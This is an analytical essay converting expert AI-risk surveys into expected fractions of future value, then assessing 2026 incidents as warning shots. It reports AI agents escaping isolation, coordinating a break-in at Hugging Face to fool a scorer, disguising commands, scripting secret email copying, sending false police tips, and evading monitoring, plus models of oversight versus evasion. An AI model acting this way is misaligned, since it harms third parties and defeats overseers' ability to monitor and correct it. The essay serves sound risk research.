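In May 2021, Rob Bensinger of MIRI sent two questions to about 117 people who worked on long-term risks from AI, at organisations including MIRI, OpenAI and DeepMind, and 44 replied. Both questions asked how likely it was that the future would be "drastically less" valuable overall than it could have been, first because of too little technical research on AI safety, and then because AI systems didn't do what the people deploying them intended. The median answers were 20% for the first question and 30% for the second, and the means were about 30% and 40%.

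These questions were about value, but Bensinger put no number on "drastically". One respondent answered 20% to both as a compromise between two readings, one in which the future is far better than the present but could have been better still, and another in which people destroy the world. Bensinger thought that losing a tenth of all reachable galaxies would clearly count as drastic. Ord uses "existential catastrophe" much more narrowly, for cases where very little of humanity's potential remains.

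A commenter suggested that Bensinger should have given a threshold, or asked what fraction of the future's value people expected to lose. Bensinger agreed that a number would have been better. He had left the term vague partly because the exact threshold hardly matters to someone who thinks a failure with advanced AI would almost always destroy more than 98% of the value. But even that person's answer gives no information about futures without such a failure.

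A little algebra shows how much the wording matters. Suppose that q is the chance that the retained fraction is at least t, and that no future is worse than extinction. The expected retained fraction is then somewhere between these limits:

lowest = t × q

highest = q + t × (1 − q)

The fraction of value is lowest if every future that passes the threshold only just passes it and the others are worth nothing. It is highest if every future that passes is worth 1 and the others fall only just short. The table applies these bounds to someone who gave the median answer of 30% to the second question and thinks nothing else could drastically reduce the future's value, so q is 0.7.

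| "Drastically less" means losing | Lowest expected fraction | Highest expected fraction |
|---|---|---|
| More than 10% of the value | 63% | 97% |
| More than 50% | 35% | 85% |
| More than 90% | 7% | 73% |

Two people could therefore both answer 30% while one expects the future to keep 7% of its value and the other expects it to keep 97%. Their answers to the commenter's alternative question would have shown this difference.

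"Less than it could have been" also needs a baseline. For the first question, Bensinger suggested a world that made an enormous research effort before anyone built AGI, for example with 10,000 well-coordinated researchers working for the equivalent of 200 years. He told respondents not to use a world in which God handed humanity a perfect program. Moorhouse and MacAskill use the best feasible future, which is probably a more demanding standard than a world with excellent safety research, so a future worth 0.9 by Bensinger's standard might be worth much less by theirs.

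Respondents also had to decide which causes counted. One answered 50% to the second question but noted that this included futures in which nobody ever builds AI advanced enough to bring about a nearly ideal outcome. The same person's answer would have been about 15% on a narrower reading of the question.

### Who answers

Carlier, Clarke and Schuett, whose results also came out in 2021, got much lower answers to a broader question. In August 2020 they sent a survey to 135 researchers in AI safety and governance, and 75 replied. They asked for the probability of an existential catastrophe due to AI, including catastrophes from deliberate misuse and from people's failure to make good use of the technology. The mean was 23% and the median was 10%, a third of the median for Bensinger's second question, which left out misuse.

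The two surveys had different mixes of respondents. Of the 27 people who told Bensinger where they worked, five were at MIRI, compared with one of 43 in the other survey. The median answer from MIRI staff to the second question was 70%. Excluding MIRI staff and the people who named no employer lowers the mean from about 40% to 28%.

The form of the questions may explain some of the remaining difference. Carlier, Clarke and Schuett offered a list of probabilities with fourteen options below 10% and only two above 90%, which could have made low answers seem normal. Bensinger let people write any number, but many of them knew that he considered the risk high. He had predicted that at least 80% of the safety researchers at five leading organisations would answer above 10% to a question close to his first one, but when he asked, 11 of 19 (58%) did.

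AI researchers in general give lower figures still. In an October 2023 survey of 2,778 people who had published in leading AI journals and conferences, the median probability that AI's overall long-run impact would be extremely bad was 5%. A separate question about people losing control of AI had a median of 10%, even though loss of control is only one way for AI to turn out extremely badly. Naming a particular cause may have made the danger easier to imagine. But the two questions also described the bad outcome differently, so it is hard to say how much of the gap comes from naming a cause.

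The most recent of these surveys covered attendees of the 2026 Summit on Existential Security, a meeting for people who lead work on existential risk. In February 2026 the organisers asked them for the probability of "human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100". Among the 59 who agreed to share their answers, the median was 25% and the mean was 34%. Half of the answers were between 14% and 50%, and all were between 5% and 95%.

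Kulveit objected that the organisers had invited people partly because they shared a set of beliefs, given them essays by prominent members of the same circle, and presented their answers as the views of the field's leaders. He guessed that the circle accounts for about 30% of thinking about existential risk and AI safety. One of the organisers agreed that the guests were a selected group but doubted the essays had influenced the answers much, because many had probably formed their views or answered the survey before reading them.

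Another critic listed five schools of thought that the usual circle doesn't cover, including MIRI, academic machine learning and the campaign to pause AI development. An attendee replied that about half of the five were decently represented. People who consider the danger small also have little reason to attend such a meeting. The 25% is therefore a useful record of what these 59 people think, but it can't show what a typical expert thinks or which experts are right.

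### What counts as disempowerment

Extinction is a fairly clear outcome, but the people at the summit had conflicting ideas of "permanent human disempowerment":

- One didn't count a future as disempowerment if the preferences people would have after reflection still had a major influence, even if humans as they exist today were gone.
- Another counted only futures in which few or no human values survive, and excluded a deliberate handover to a successor species that kept many of them.
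- A third gave extinction less than a 10% chance and saw a significant chance of disempowerment, but thought that disempowerment might not make the future bad.
- A fourth wondered how far most people control what they do with their time even now.

The retained fraction after disempowerment must be close to 0 for the second person but might be 0.8 for the third. If each gave disempowerment a 20% chance, that outcome would add almost nothing to the second person's expected retained fraction and 16 percentage points to the third's. Averaging their probabilities would therefore combine estimates of two different outcomes.

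It's also unclear whether the question covers a takeover by a small group of people using AI, because some humans would still have enormous power. But 43 of the 59 respondents wanted more resources to go towards preventing such a takeover, so the 25% may leave out some of the losses that worried them.

### Sudden and gradual scenarios

Carlier, Clarke and Schuett also asked respondents to suppose that AI had caused an existential catastrophe, and to divide the probability among five scenarios and an "other" category. The scenario descriptions in the table follow the survey's, but the column on pace is an interpretation.

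| Scenario | Pace | What people lose |
|---|---|---|
| One AI with hostile goals quickly becomes able to dominate the world | Sudden | Nearly everything of value |
| Many AIs learn to seek influence, then fail catastrophically once they are capable enough | Gradual, then sudden | Their lives, or all influence over the future |
| AIs pursue goals that are easy to measure instead of what people care about | Gradual | Some influence over the future |
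| AI makes a war between humans far worse | Probably sudden | Not specified |
| People deliberately misuse AI | Probably sudden | Not specified |

The second and third scenarios come from Christiano's *What failure looks like*. The median probability was 10% to 12.5% for each of the five scenarios and 20% for "other". The mean was 15% to 18% for each scenario and 25% for "other".

The published summary gives no totals for sudden and gradual catastrophes, but the means allow a rough estimate if each scenario gets 15% and "other" gets 25%, which adds up to 100%. If only the third scenario counts as gradual, gradual catastrophes get 15% and sudden ones 60%. If the second also counts as gradual, gradual catastrophes get 30% and sudden ones 45%, but the sudden share is then larger only because it includes war and misuse. Among the three scenarios with misaligned AI, respondents on average gave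 about equal weight to a sudden takeover, a gradual loss of influence, and a gradual process that ends suddenly.

The scenarios also combine the speed of the loss with its extent. Only the gradual scenario explicitly has people losing just *some* of their influence, and the sudden takeover by definition leaves almost nothing of value. A respondent who expected a sudden but partial loss, or a gradual loss of everything, would have had to choose a scenario that didn't fit or put the probability under "other".

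Respondents also disagreed a lot, which the means don't show. For every scenario, at least one person gave a probability of 70% or more. The median respondent rated their confidence at 2 on a scale from 0 (random answers) to 6 (complete certainty). Most respondents (69%) said they considered the sudden takeover less likely than they had when they first worked in the field.

All of these percentages assume that a catastrophe has happened. Someone who thinks a catastrophe has a 10% chance of happening, and a 12.5% chance of being gradual if it does, gives the gradual scenario a 1.25% chance overall.

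More recently, Kendiukhov's *AI Doom Markets* reported on a play-money prediction market about how AI would kill everyone, if it did. The leading answer was a "slow squeeze", in which AI gradually takes over resources, and an engineered pandemic came second. This is very weak evidence, because traders who turned out to be right would not be alive to collect their winnings.

### Thresholds and classes of value

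Some personal estimates come closer to a fraction of value. In *If Artificial General Intelligence has an okay outcome*, a question on the prediction site Manifold, Yudkowsky calls an outcome "okay" if it achieves at least 20% of the greatest value a good transition to advanced AI could have achieved, and the people alive at the time don't die or suffer some other awful fate.

Traders on this question bet on what the reason will be if the outcome is okay, so their probabilities don't measure how likely an okay outcome is. In March 2026, they gave the highest probability, 17%, to the answer that something "just works", such as training an AI on human writing and then rewarding it for being kind. They gave 3% to an AI whose strange motives nobody could align but which happens to fill the universe with happy life and treat people well, and 1.3% to a balance of power among many AIs, with a big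 share for humanity.

Yudkowsky described the 20% threshold as arbitrary and personal. One commenter asked why 0.00002% shouldn't be okay, since even that would be unimaginably large. Another objected to calling a future with hundreds of galaxies of humans bad for humans. An okay outcome would need 4 billion galaxies, assuming that value is proportional to resources and that 20 billion galaxies are reachable, the figure given earlier.

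Yudkowsky's definition of an okay outcome sets conditions on both present lives and the long future. An outcome would fail it if everyone lived happily in a universe that achieved 19% of its potential, or if everyone died and left successors who achieved 90%. Even without the condition about deaths, a 50% chance of an okay outcome would imply only that the expected retained fraction is between 10% and 60%, by the earlier formula.

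Soares (2022), in *Superintelligent AI is necessary for an amazing future, but far from sufficient*, divides outcomes into seven classes, which he developed with Bensinger:

- Strong utopia: people realise at least 95% of the future's potential value.
- Weak utopia: the future loses more than that, but is at least as good as filling the reachable universe with glorious, merely human civilisations.
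- Pretty good: worse than that, but at least as good as filling it with lives like that of a fairly happy person in 2022.
- Conscious meh: worse again, but no worse than an empty universe, with a lot of conscious experience.
- Unconscious meh: the same, with little or no conscious experience.
- Weak dystopia: worse than an empty universe.
- Strong dystopia: about as bad as physics allows.

Soares gave odds for each class in four scenarios. In the first, people solve every problem of aiming superintelligence at what they would ideally want. In the second, they somehow never build it. In the third, aliens who have aligned their own superintelligence arrive and take over. In the fourth, people build a misaligned superintelligence. The table converts his odds to rounded percentages, with a dash for anything less than 0.5%.

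| | Aligned AI | Humans without superintelligence | Aliens | Misaligned AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong utopia | Nearly 100% | 3% | 1% | – |
| Weak utopia | – | 15% | 1% | – |
| Pretty good | – | 21% | 43% | – |
| Conscious meh | – | 15% | 22% | 10% |
| Unconscious meh | – | 42% | 27% | 90% |
| Weak dystopia | – | 3% | 5% | – |
| Strong dystopia | – | – | – | – |

Soares calls these very rough and unstable guesses. The first column is close to true by definition. The second is pessimistic mostly because Soares gives an 80% chance that humans without superintelligence would lose their part of the universe to aliens or alien-built AI. If they kept it, his odds imply an 82% chance of a strong or weak utopia. He is therefore much more optimistic about human control than one might expect from the low estimates of Flourishing, although a weak utopia could still fall far short of the best future.

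Only the first class has a stated value, so readers have to choose values for the others. For humans without superintelligence, if a strong utopia is worth 1, a weak utopia 0.9, a pretty good future 0.5, and everything below "pretty good" 0, the expected retained fraction is about 27%. If a weak utopia is instead worth 0.1 and a pretty good future 0.01, it is about 5%. Soares thinks that giving up superintelligence would make the future orders of magnitude worse, which fits the lower figures better.

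The choice of fractions matters much less for misaligned AI. Soares gives the top three classes together less than a 1.5% chance, so they can add at most 1.5 percentage points to the expected fraction of value. If the "conscious meh" futures were worth 0.1, they would add one more point. His estimate for this scenario is therefore close to zero for almost any set of fractions.

### Converting Christiano's estimates

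In 2023 Christiano published several estimates together to stop people confusing them. He put the chance of an AI takeover at 22%. He also gave a 20% chance that most people die within ten years of someone building AI powerful enough to make human labour obsolete, and a 46% chance that humanity irreversibly damages its future in the same period.

These estimates overlap. Half of the 22% chance of AI takeover involves most people dying, so those 11 percentage points are also part of the 20% chance that most people die. The other 9 points come from other causes, such as a more destructive war. The 46% chance of an irreversibly damaged future includes all of these cases, plus a 15% chance of other permanent damage, such as a lasting dystopia, unwise commitments, or people driving themselves crazy. Most people die in fewer than half of the futures he considers irreversibly damaged (20 of the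 46 percentage points).

We can divide the estimates into outcomes that don't overlap and assign each one the fraction of value that would survive it. The probabilities in the table are Christiano's. The fractions illustrate a pessimistic and an optimistic view.

| Outcome | Probability | Low fraction | High fraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI takeover, and most people die | 11% | 0 | 0.1 |
| AI takeover, but most people survive | 11% | 0 | 0.3 |
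| No takeover, but most people die | 9% | 0 | 0.3 |
| Other permanent damage | 15% | 0 | 0.5 |
| None of these | 54% | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| **Expected retained fraction** | | **5%** | **63%** |

The low fractions come from counting permanent damage as total loss and sharing MacAskill's pessimism about the remaining futures. The high ones come from assuming that AIs in power do some good with what they take, that survivors of a war partly recover, and that many of the other permanently damaged futures keep half their value.

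Both columns use the same probabilities, but one total is more than ten times the other. About three quarters of the gap comes from the last outcome, in which none of the disasters happens. Using the high fractions for the four bad outcomes and the low fraction for the last one gives a total of 20%, while the reverse gives 49%. For this set of estimates, deciding how good an undamaged future would be narrows the answer more than deciding how much value would survive a takeover.

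The total could even be below 5%. A commenter asked Christiano how bad the futures without mass death would be, noting the enormous difference between Orwell's *1984* and deliberate, efficient torture. His estimates don't distinguish between them. If the "other permanent damage" were worth −0.5 on average, the low total would fall to about −2%.

The probabilities are uncertain too. Christiano said to treat them as having half a significant figure, and that he might say 33%, 50% or 66% on different days. If the chance of permanent damage rose from 33% to 66%, with damaged futures worth nothing and the others worth 0.9, the expected retained fraction would fall from 60% to 31%. That range is wide, but narrower than the range from changing only the value of an undamaged future.

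A commenter on Christiano's estimates gave another set, which leaves more probability for unexpected outcomes. It puts the chance of doom at 31%, including a 24% chance of a takeover, and the chance that things turn out fine at 36%. The remaining 33% is for events that fit none of these categories. If those events could leave anything from none to all of the future's value, they alone make the expected fraction of value that survives uncertain by 33 percentage points.

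The estimates also depend on what people do to prevent a catastrophe. Christiano's 15% chance that AI systems built by humans take over assumes realistic efforts to stop them, and he put it at about 50% if nobody made any effort. Another participant in the discussion gave more than 95% for a catastrophe if governance was absent or mostly ineffective. Comparing that 95% with the 15% makes the disagreement look larger than it is, because the two estimates assume different levels of prevention.

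Christiano's estimates are much easier to convert for people now living, because the conversion requires no moral theory. By "most people die" he meant that more than half are killed, and he said the probability of this was close to the average share of people he expected to be killed. That share is therefore about 20%, or 1.6 billion of 8 billion people, so the expected share surviving the ten years is about 80%.

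The same fractions wouldn't suit everyone's idea of doom. Another commenter on Christiano's estimates reports that Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, has put his probability of doom at about 12% and the chance of human extinction by 2050 at 9% or more. Extinction by 2050 therefore accounts for at least three quarters of his probability of doom. The commenter gave a similar chance of extinction by 2050, 10%, but a 60% probability of doom, so extinction by then accounts for only a sixth of it.

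### Asking for the fraction itself

No survey published in 2025 or 2026 seems to have asked experts what fraction of the future's value they expect to remain. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) covers the related subject of AI's effect on the United States over the next 20 years. The experts and superforecasters tended to be more optimistic about AI than the public. But a 20-year forecast doesn't settle how much value will survive in the long run, because society could prosper for 20 years and then suffer a permanent loss, as proponents of the gradual disempowerment thesis expect, or recover fully from a terrible decade.

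Anyone asking experts directly about the fraction of value would have to define the best attainable future, specify whether extinction counts as zero, and allow negative answers. Asking separately about futures with and without a catastrophe would show whether two experts disagree about the danger or about what is worth having afterwards. Experts could also be asked what share of people now living would survive.

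Some of the disagreement would still be moral, since people who expect the same future can value it very differently. An average of their answers might match nobody's view, and learning more about AI wouldn't bring those answers closer together. A survey could separate values from forecasts by describing several futures in detail, asking people to value each one, and then asking how likely each is.

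## Whether early harms give warning that is acted on

Some of the disagreement between these forecasts can be checked against events. A warning shot is useful only if it comes early enough, people hear about it, and they change what they do. There is a little evidence on these three conditions from 2026, when AI agents at several companies broke into computer systems that nobody had asked them to enter.

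### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could exploit software flaws. It ran about 1,200 agents, each with its own task, and meant to keep them apart from one another and off the internet. The agents found ways to communicate. In less than a week they posted more than 70,000 messages and files on one improvised message board, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

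These counts come from METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two staff members of METR, which evaluates AI systems, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI to prepare it. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, Cotra (2026), one of the three, writes that she had expected to find a few agents that had escaped separately and wanted to steal the answers to their tasks. In fact, the agents already had a general trick for working out the answers. They expected the automated scorer to check their method, and most of those that attacked Hugging Face were looking for information to help them fool the scorer.

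Some agents risked failing their own tasks to run experiments for the group, often under pressure from other agents. About 7% of the transcripts the investigators examined contained commands disguised as other commands. These disguises were small and fairly obvious tests, but Cotra notes that more extensive ones might have been harder to find.

She also writes that, compared with the cheating known six months earlier, the incident feels "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". She is judging the agents' behaviour, including how many took part, how well they cooperated, how long they pursued an unwanted goal, and how much they deceived. They were much further from takeover in terms of power, since they ran on OpenAI's computers and wanted a high score on a test. A commenter suggested that "rogue agency" might be the wrong description for systems that were simply trying very hard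 to finish a task. But instrumental convergence could make even systems with ordinary goals dangerous.

### How much time a warning leaves

Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity in its own systems on 19 July, eight days after the attack began, and said two days later that its agents were involved. An eight-day delay hardly matters if a disaster takes years to develop, but it would be too long in the case that Yudkowsky and Soares fear, where an AI strikes within a week.

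Cotra thinks agents will probably be able to set up a covert, lasting presence inside an AI company within six months, by about the end of February 2027. The agents could then recruit newer models and weaken the company's monitoring, until the company, and later governments, depended on systems they no longer controlled. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, gave a similar timeline in a September essay. IBTimes UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears* quotes his warning that in 6 to 12 months a swarm of agents could take over the whole internet with a network of hijacked computers and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

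Christiano, who had long expected AI to develop fairly gradually, now sees a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control in the very near term, according to Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026). His warning carries extra weight because it goes against his earlier expectations. But these are all personal judgements, and they concern different events. People could probably recover from a temporary loss of the internet, though the damage would be great, whereas Christiano means a loss of control that nobody can reverse.

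The time available to act on a warning will shrink if AI speeds up AI research. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) examines the possibility that years of advances could take months or less. The group includes Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic. In 2023, the best AI systems could do only AI research tasks that take experts a few seconds, but they can now do some that take hours or days. Anthropic reports that AI wrote over 80% of its approved code in May 2026, up from a few per cent in January 2025. Some tentative extrapolations suggest that AI will complete months-long research projects by mid-2028.

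Better AI can do more research, but the discoveries that remain are harder to make. Economists summarise the balance in a number, r, called the returns to research effort. If AI does all the research, progress accelerates while r is above 1 and gradually slows if r is below 1. Historical data for three areas of AI research give central estimates between 1.2 and 1.9. Chan and colleagues calculate that if r stayed in that range and nothing else slowed progress, AI would be progressing ten times as fast as today within about a year and a half.

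Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, ask whether AI is already speeding up its own progress enough to keep the acceleration going. In their basic model, more efficient algorithms affect the search for further improvements directly, and also indirectly by making AI a better researcher. With human labour and computing power held fixed, progress accelerates if

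direct effect + effect through better AI > 1

Each effect is the percentage change in the rate of new improvements when algorithms become 1% more efficient. Suppose the direct effect is 0.4 and the effect through better AI is 0.5. The total is 0.9, so the growth rate falls over time. If AI becomes more useful in research and its effect rises to 0.7, the total is 1.1 and the growth rate rises.

On one estimate from the available data, each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, an overall score of AI abilities, would have to make AI research at least 15% more productive for the acceleration in AI progress to sustain itself. The gain has been about 9% per point since companies launched coding agents. Over ten points, a 9% gain per point multiplies productivity by about 2.4, and a 15% gain by about 4. By this estimate the acceleration is not yet self-sustaining, but the gain per point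 has been rising and could soon pass 15%.

The two papers conflict less than they seem to, because the estimates of r apply to a future in which AI does all the research, while the 9% applies to the present, when people still do much of it. Chan's group agrees that AI hasn't reached the threshold.

Even fully automated research might run short of useful data or computing power for experiments, and training a leading model can take three months or more. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) shows that growth can approach infinity at a fixed date only if the time between generations quickly approaches zero. If one generation of AI takes three months and each later one takes half as long as the one before, infinitely many would fit into six months. If every generation takes three months, only eight fit into two years. But if each generation is twice as productive as the last,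 those eight would still increase productivity 256-fold, so institutions might not have time to react even to this slower growth.

The AI Futures Project moved its forecasts towards earlier dates during 2026. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) describes the August forecasts as slightly shorter than before. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) lists the next update, from November, under the title "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All".

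Faster AI research wouldn't speed everything up equally. Cunningham and colleagues consider the case where AI gets better at AI research but not much better at other work. Chan and colleagues think defence has a chance of keeping pace with attack in computing, where AI can speed up both. Biology is more worrying. AI could help design viruses and vaccines equally well, but a virus spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture a vaccine and give it to each patient.

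Those who expect sudden loss can take these estimates to mean that one of the last useful warnings may already have come. They would have to reconsider if AI did nearly all AI research for several years and progress stayed roughly steady. Narayanan and Kapoor expect change outside the laboratory to stay slow even if AI research speeds up, so they would have to reconsider if faster research led to similar jumps in medicine, industry and warfare within a year or two. A gradual loss of control could happen at many speeds, but it would lack its main mechanism if competition didn't push institutions to replace people even after AI could do the work better.

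### Whether the failures were linked

People can repair failures much more easily if the failures happen one at a time. In the attack on Hugging Face, agents used messages to divide up the work and build on one another's results. This is much better evidence that they acted together than the fact that about 58% of the agents joined. If each agent had independently had a 58% chance of attacking, about 700 would still have done so, give or take 17.

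The agents also had a common origin. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says that a single internal research model was mainly responsible. Copies of one model are likely to respond to the same situation in similar ways. The cooperation wasn't a single accident, since these agents set up four message boards on the same software repository and communicated in at least two places on the open internet.

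Other developers also had incidents. The table lists cases from Tribune Online's *What Happens When Autonomous AI Agents Go Rogue?* and one from CBS News' *AI models are behaving unexpectedly*.

| Date in 2026 | Developer | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| April to July | Anthropic | Claude models entered the systems of three organisations |
| May | Google | A Gemini model entered the systems of three companies |
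| June | OpenAI | A research agent accessed an Australian government portal for health statistics |
| July | Anthropic | A model sent police in Philadelphia a false anonymous tip about a homicide |
| Reported in August | Anthropic | A model created fake identities and tried to persuade real people to approve malicious code |

In these accounts, no company's agents worked with another's, but failures can share a cause without any communication. The break-ins by Claude and Gemini both happened after somebody set up a test environment wrongly. That is fairly encouraging, since companies can learn to set up tests properly, whereas a shared flaw in how they train AI would be much harder to correct. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers acted against their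 users' intentions, broke out of tests or faked results. These are only the incidents METR knows about, so they don't show how often failures occur or how many are linked.

Failures can also look linked when they aren't. In November 2026, disruptions hit Microsoft, the US aviation authority, United Airlines and the bank JPMorgan Chase. Markwayne Mullin, the Secretary of Homeland Security, said in a television interview that an unnamed contact thought superintelligence could be responsible. Mullin called the disruptions unrelated and said he was 98% certain they weren't cyberattacks. IBTimes UK reported that the aviation authority had trouble with a router installation, the bank with a software bug and Microsoft with network capacity. False alarms like this could make people slower to believe a real warning.

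Yudkowsky and Soares can point out that hundreds of copies of a model coordinated a break-in without instructions from anyone. But these agents acted long before they could win, and left an enormous written record. More early, clumsy attempts by increasingly capable systems would weaken the case for a treacherous turn without warning, though they wouldn't rule out a fatal attempt later.

The shared model is the most important detail for Christiano's account, in which gradual decline is followed by a correlated failure. If copies of that model had been running payments and power grids, they might all have shown the same weakness at once. The AI researcher Stuart Russell makes a similar point in Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’*, saying that OpenAI lost control of a large part of its own computing infrastructure and that something similar could easily happen in financial markets.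 A cascade will look less likely if AI systems take over such work and still fail separately for years.

Those who expect recoverable harm can reply that the damage was limited. OpenAI said customer data and services weren't affected, though the agents exposed some private data. A failure that spread from one developer's models to another's, or continued after the operators tried to shut it down, would be strong evidence against their view.

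### What companies and governments did

OpenAI slowed its AI training twice. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported on 18 August that the company had paused frontier training and shifted resources towards safety. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* refers to the July incident and to early evidence that Astra, an upcoming model, might reach the "critical" level of hacking ability under the company's own rules. In September, a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access, and OpenAI again stopped training its most capable models.

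This pause lasted 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of its restricted environments, repaired the flaws they found, and resumed training on 1 October without internet access. One flaw was in a data compression tool that many websites use, so the exercise also helped people outside the company.

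The July incident therefore changed OpenAI's behaviour, but the first round of repairs didn't prevent another escape about two months later. The September escape was smaller, and two incidents are too few to show a trend. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that METR and Redwood Research found further weaknesses in a pilot review, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the two groups it had patched every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but they hadn't verified this.

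On 18 November, OpenAI disclosed that another agent had written scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient, but never ran them. OpenAI suspects that training meant to help models resist prompt injections (malicious instructions hidden in the material an AI reads) caused the behaviour.

The public didn't always hear of such failures from the companies. *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident* (MacDonald, 2026) describes how OpenAI's agents hijacked a German wiki forum. OpenAI hadn't disclosed the incident before Reuters reported it. Since July, OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, which suggests that many incidents went unnoticed or unreported at the time.

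Existing legal reporting requirements either don't adequately cover the AI that companies use for their own research or don't specify what companies must report, according to Chan and colleagues. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) similarly criticizes rules that apply only once a company releases a product to the public, because they would miss a dangerous system that escaped during research.

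Deciding in advance what should trigger a response is also hard. *Comprehension Audits* cites a survey in which 14 of 25 AI researchers ranked automated AI research as a serious or primary risk, but researchers doubted that anyone could define effective red lines for it. One said: "The more concrete your red line, the more decoupled it becomes" from the danger. For example, if a government banned AI from training its successor without human approval, a company could comply by having someone approve every run without understanding it.

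Amodei responded to the summer's events with an essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier", which called for slower development, stronger safeguards and more cooperation. The US government chose a voluntary approach. On 29 September, President Trump and the leaders of six technology companies signed a one-page accord on what the government now calls "super intelligence". The commitments include internal controls, a team to check them, outside audits and board oversight, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). A new government task force is due to report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days of its creation in early October.

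The companies agreed on dates at a meeting on 3 December, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). They are to set up an internal team and hire an external auditor by 31 December. By 31 January 2027 they are to have minimum standards for internal controls, and they will "aim" to have an independent board committee review their compliance. The January deadline is nearly seven months after the attack on Hugging Face. It is also about a month before the end of the six months in which Cotra expects agents to become capable of a lasting covert presence, so if she is right, the response will be barely in time even if every company keeps its promise.

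Narayanan and Kapoor can cite the pauses, repairs and notifications as an example of institutions adapting. Their position would be harder to defend if similar escapes continued after the repairs and did more damage each time. Yudkowsky and Soares can answer that OpenAI resumed training its most capable models within two weeks, and that they had predicted survivors would draw the wrong lesson. Binding limits that governments kept in place for years despite pressure from competitors would count against that prediction.

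People who fear a gradual loss of control may be more concerned that OpenAI used AI agents to find the flaws in its defences. This was a sensible way to test them, but a company that needs AI to supervise AI becomes more dependent on it each time it does so. If companies instead accepted lasting commercial losses to keep people able to do this work themselves, that would be evidence against the view that competition makes a gradual loss of control unstoppable.

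### A model of the race between oversight and evasion

EleutherAI, an AI research group, has built a mathematical model of whether people can keep up as AI helps build later AI. The model divides that work into cooperative work, which makes later systems easier to oversee and correct, and uncooperative work, which makes them harder to oversee. Each kind tends to produce more of itself in the next generation. Cooperative work also accidentally produces some uncooperative work, which EleutherAI calls leakage, but in the model uncooperative work never accidentally produces cooperative work.

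People and cooperative AI develop ways to detect and fix misbehaviour. Uncooperative AI develops ways to avoid detection, and systems also become harder to monitor as they grow more complex. If m is the stock of monitoring methods and e is everything that evades them, then

fraction of misbehaviour observed = m / (m + e)

EleutherAI's central estimates start with 5% of AI work being uncooperative and half of the misbehaviour visible, so developers would see misbehaviour in about 2.5% of that work.

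A simplified version shows why repairs matter so much. Suppose AI does all the work, both kinds reproduce equally well, and every repair turns uncooperative work into cooperative work. Let u be the uncooperative share, f the fraction of misbehaviour that developers fix, and k the rate of leakage. In the long run, u settles where

u = (1 − f) × (u + k × (1 − u))

| Misbehaviour that developers fix | Long-run uncooperative share if leakage is 5% | Long-run uncooperative share if leakage is 2.5% |
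|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5% | 2% |
| 20% | 17% | 9% |
| 10% | 31% | 18% |
| None | 100% | 100% |

If developers fix nothing, any leakage eventually leads to total failure, because cooperative work keeps turning into uncooperative work and nothing reverses the change.

In EleutherAI's full model, the uncooperative share settles at about 25% under the central estimates. EleutherAI treats anything above 10% as high risk but admits this threshold is somewhat arbitrary. Halving the leakage, tripling monitoring effort, or fixing known problems about six times as fast would each bring the share below 10%. Faster fixes alone could never reduce it below about 8%, because developers can fix only the problems they have found.

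Failure in the model is usually smooth but can still be fast. EleutherAI measures time from the moment when AI contributes as much to AI development as people do. Among simulated futures where the uncooperative share ends above 20%, the median time to pass 20% is about 1.4 years. The fastest quarter pass it within about five months, and the slowest quarter take more than three years. These times assume that AI labour keeps growing at its present rate.

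About 35% of the simulated futures end well. The chance of a good ending rises to 60% if observed misbehaviour is no higher than today when AI contributes as much as people, and falls to 29% if it is higher. These figures imply that observed misbehaviour would be no higher than today at that point in only about a fifth of the futures. By the time AI contributes five times as much as people, the gap is wider, with chances of 79% and 22%.

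A rising rate of misbehaviour is a useful warning, but a low rate doesn't prove that things are going well. For every good future in the simulations, EleutherAI found a bad one whose observed rate of misbehaviour stayed within two percentage points of the good one's indefinitely.

A sudden change in AI behaviour may be easier to see than a gradual one. If a new generation of AI became uncooperative all at once, it would misbehave for a while before it got better at hiding this, so the observed rate of misbehaviour would rise noticeably. A slow deterioration could reach the same point without a noticeable rise. EleutherAI's example of this assumes that monitoring catches only about 7% of misbehaviour, a lower rate than the group considers plausible.

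The model leaves out the possibility that Yudkowsky and Soares fear most, an AI that does every task well until it can win. The model classifies behaviour task by task, so it would count such an AI as cooperative until then. It also assumes that all misbehaviour is reproduced in later systems, which EleutherAI says isn't true today. If only a tenth of it were, the uncooperative share would settle at about 1.5%, close to what those who expect recoverable harm would hope for. Because the model assumes that policy never changes, it can be used to test whether a warning would be visible but not whether anyone would act on it.

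EleutherAI suggests keeping old models and testing them again with newer methods, which could narrow these possibilities. If retests of the same model keep finding more misbehaviour, the original test must have missed a lot. Anthropic's published results already show this pattern. Once retests stop finding more, researchers would have a better estimate of how much the original test missed.

### Signs of declining human influence

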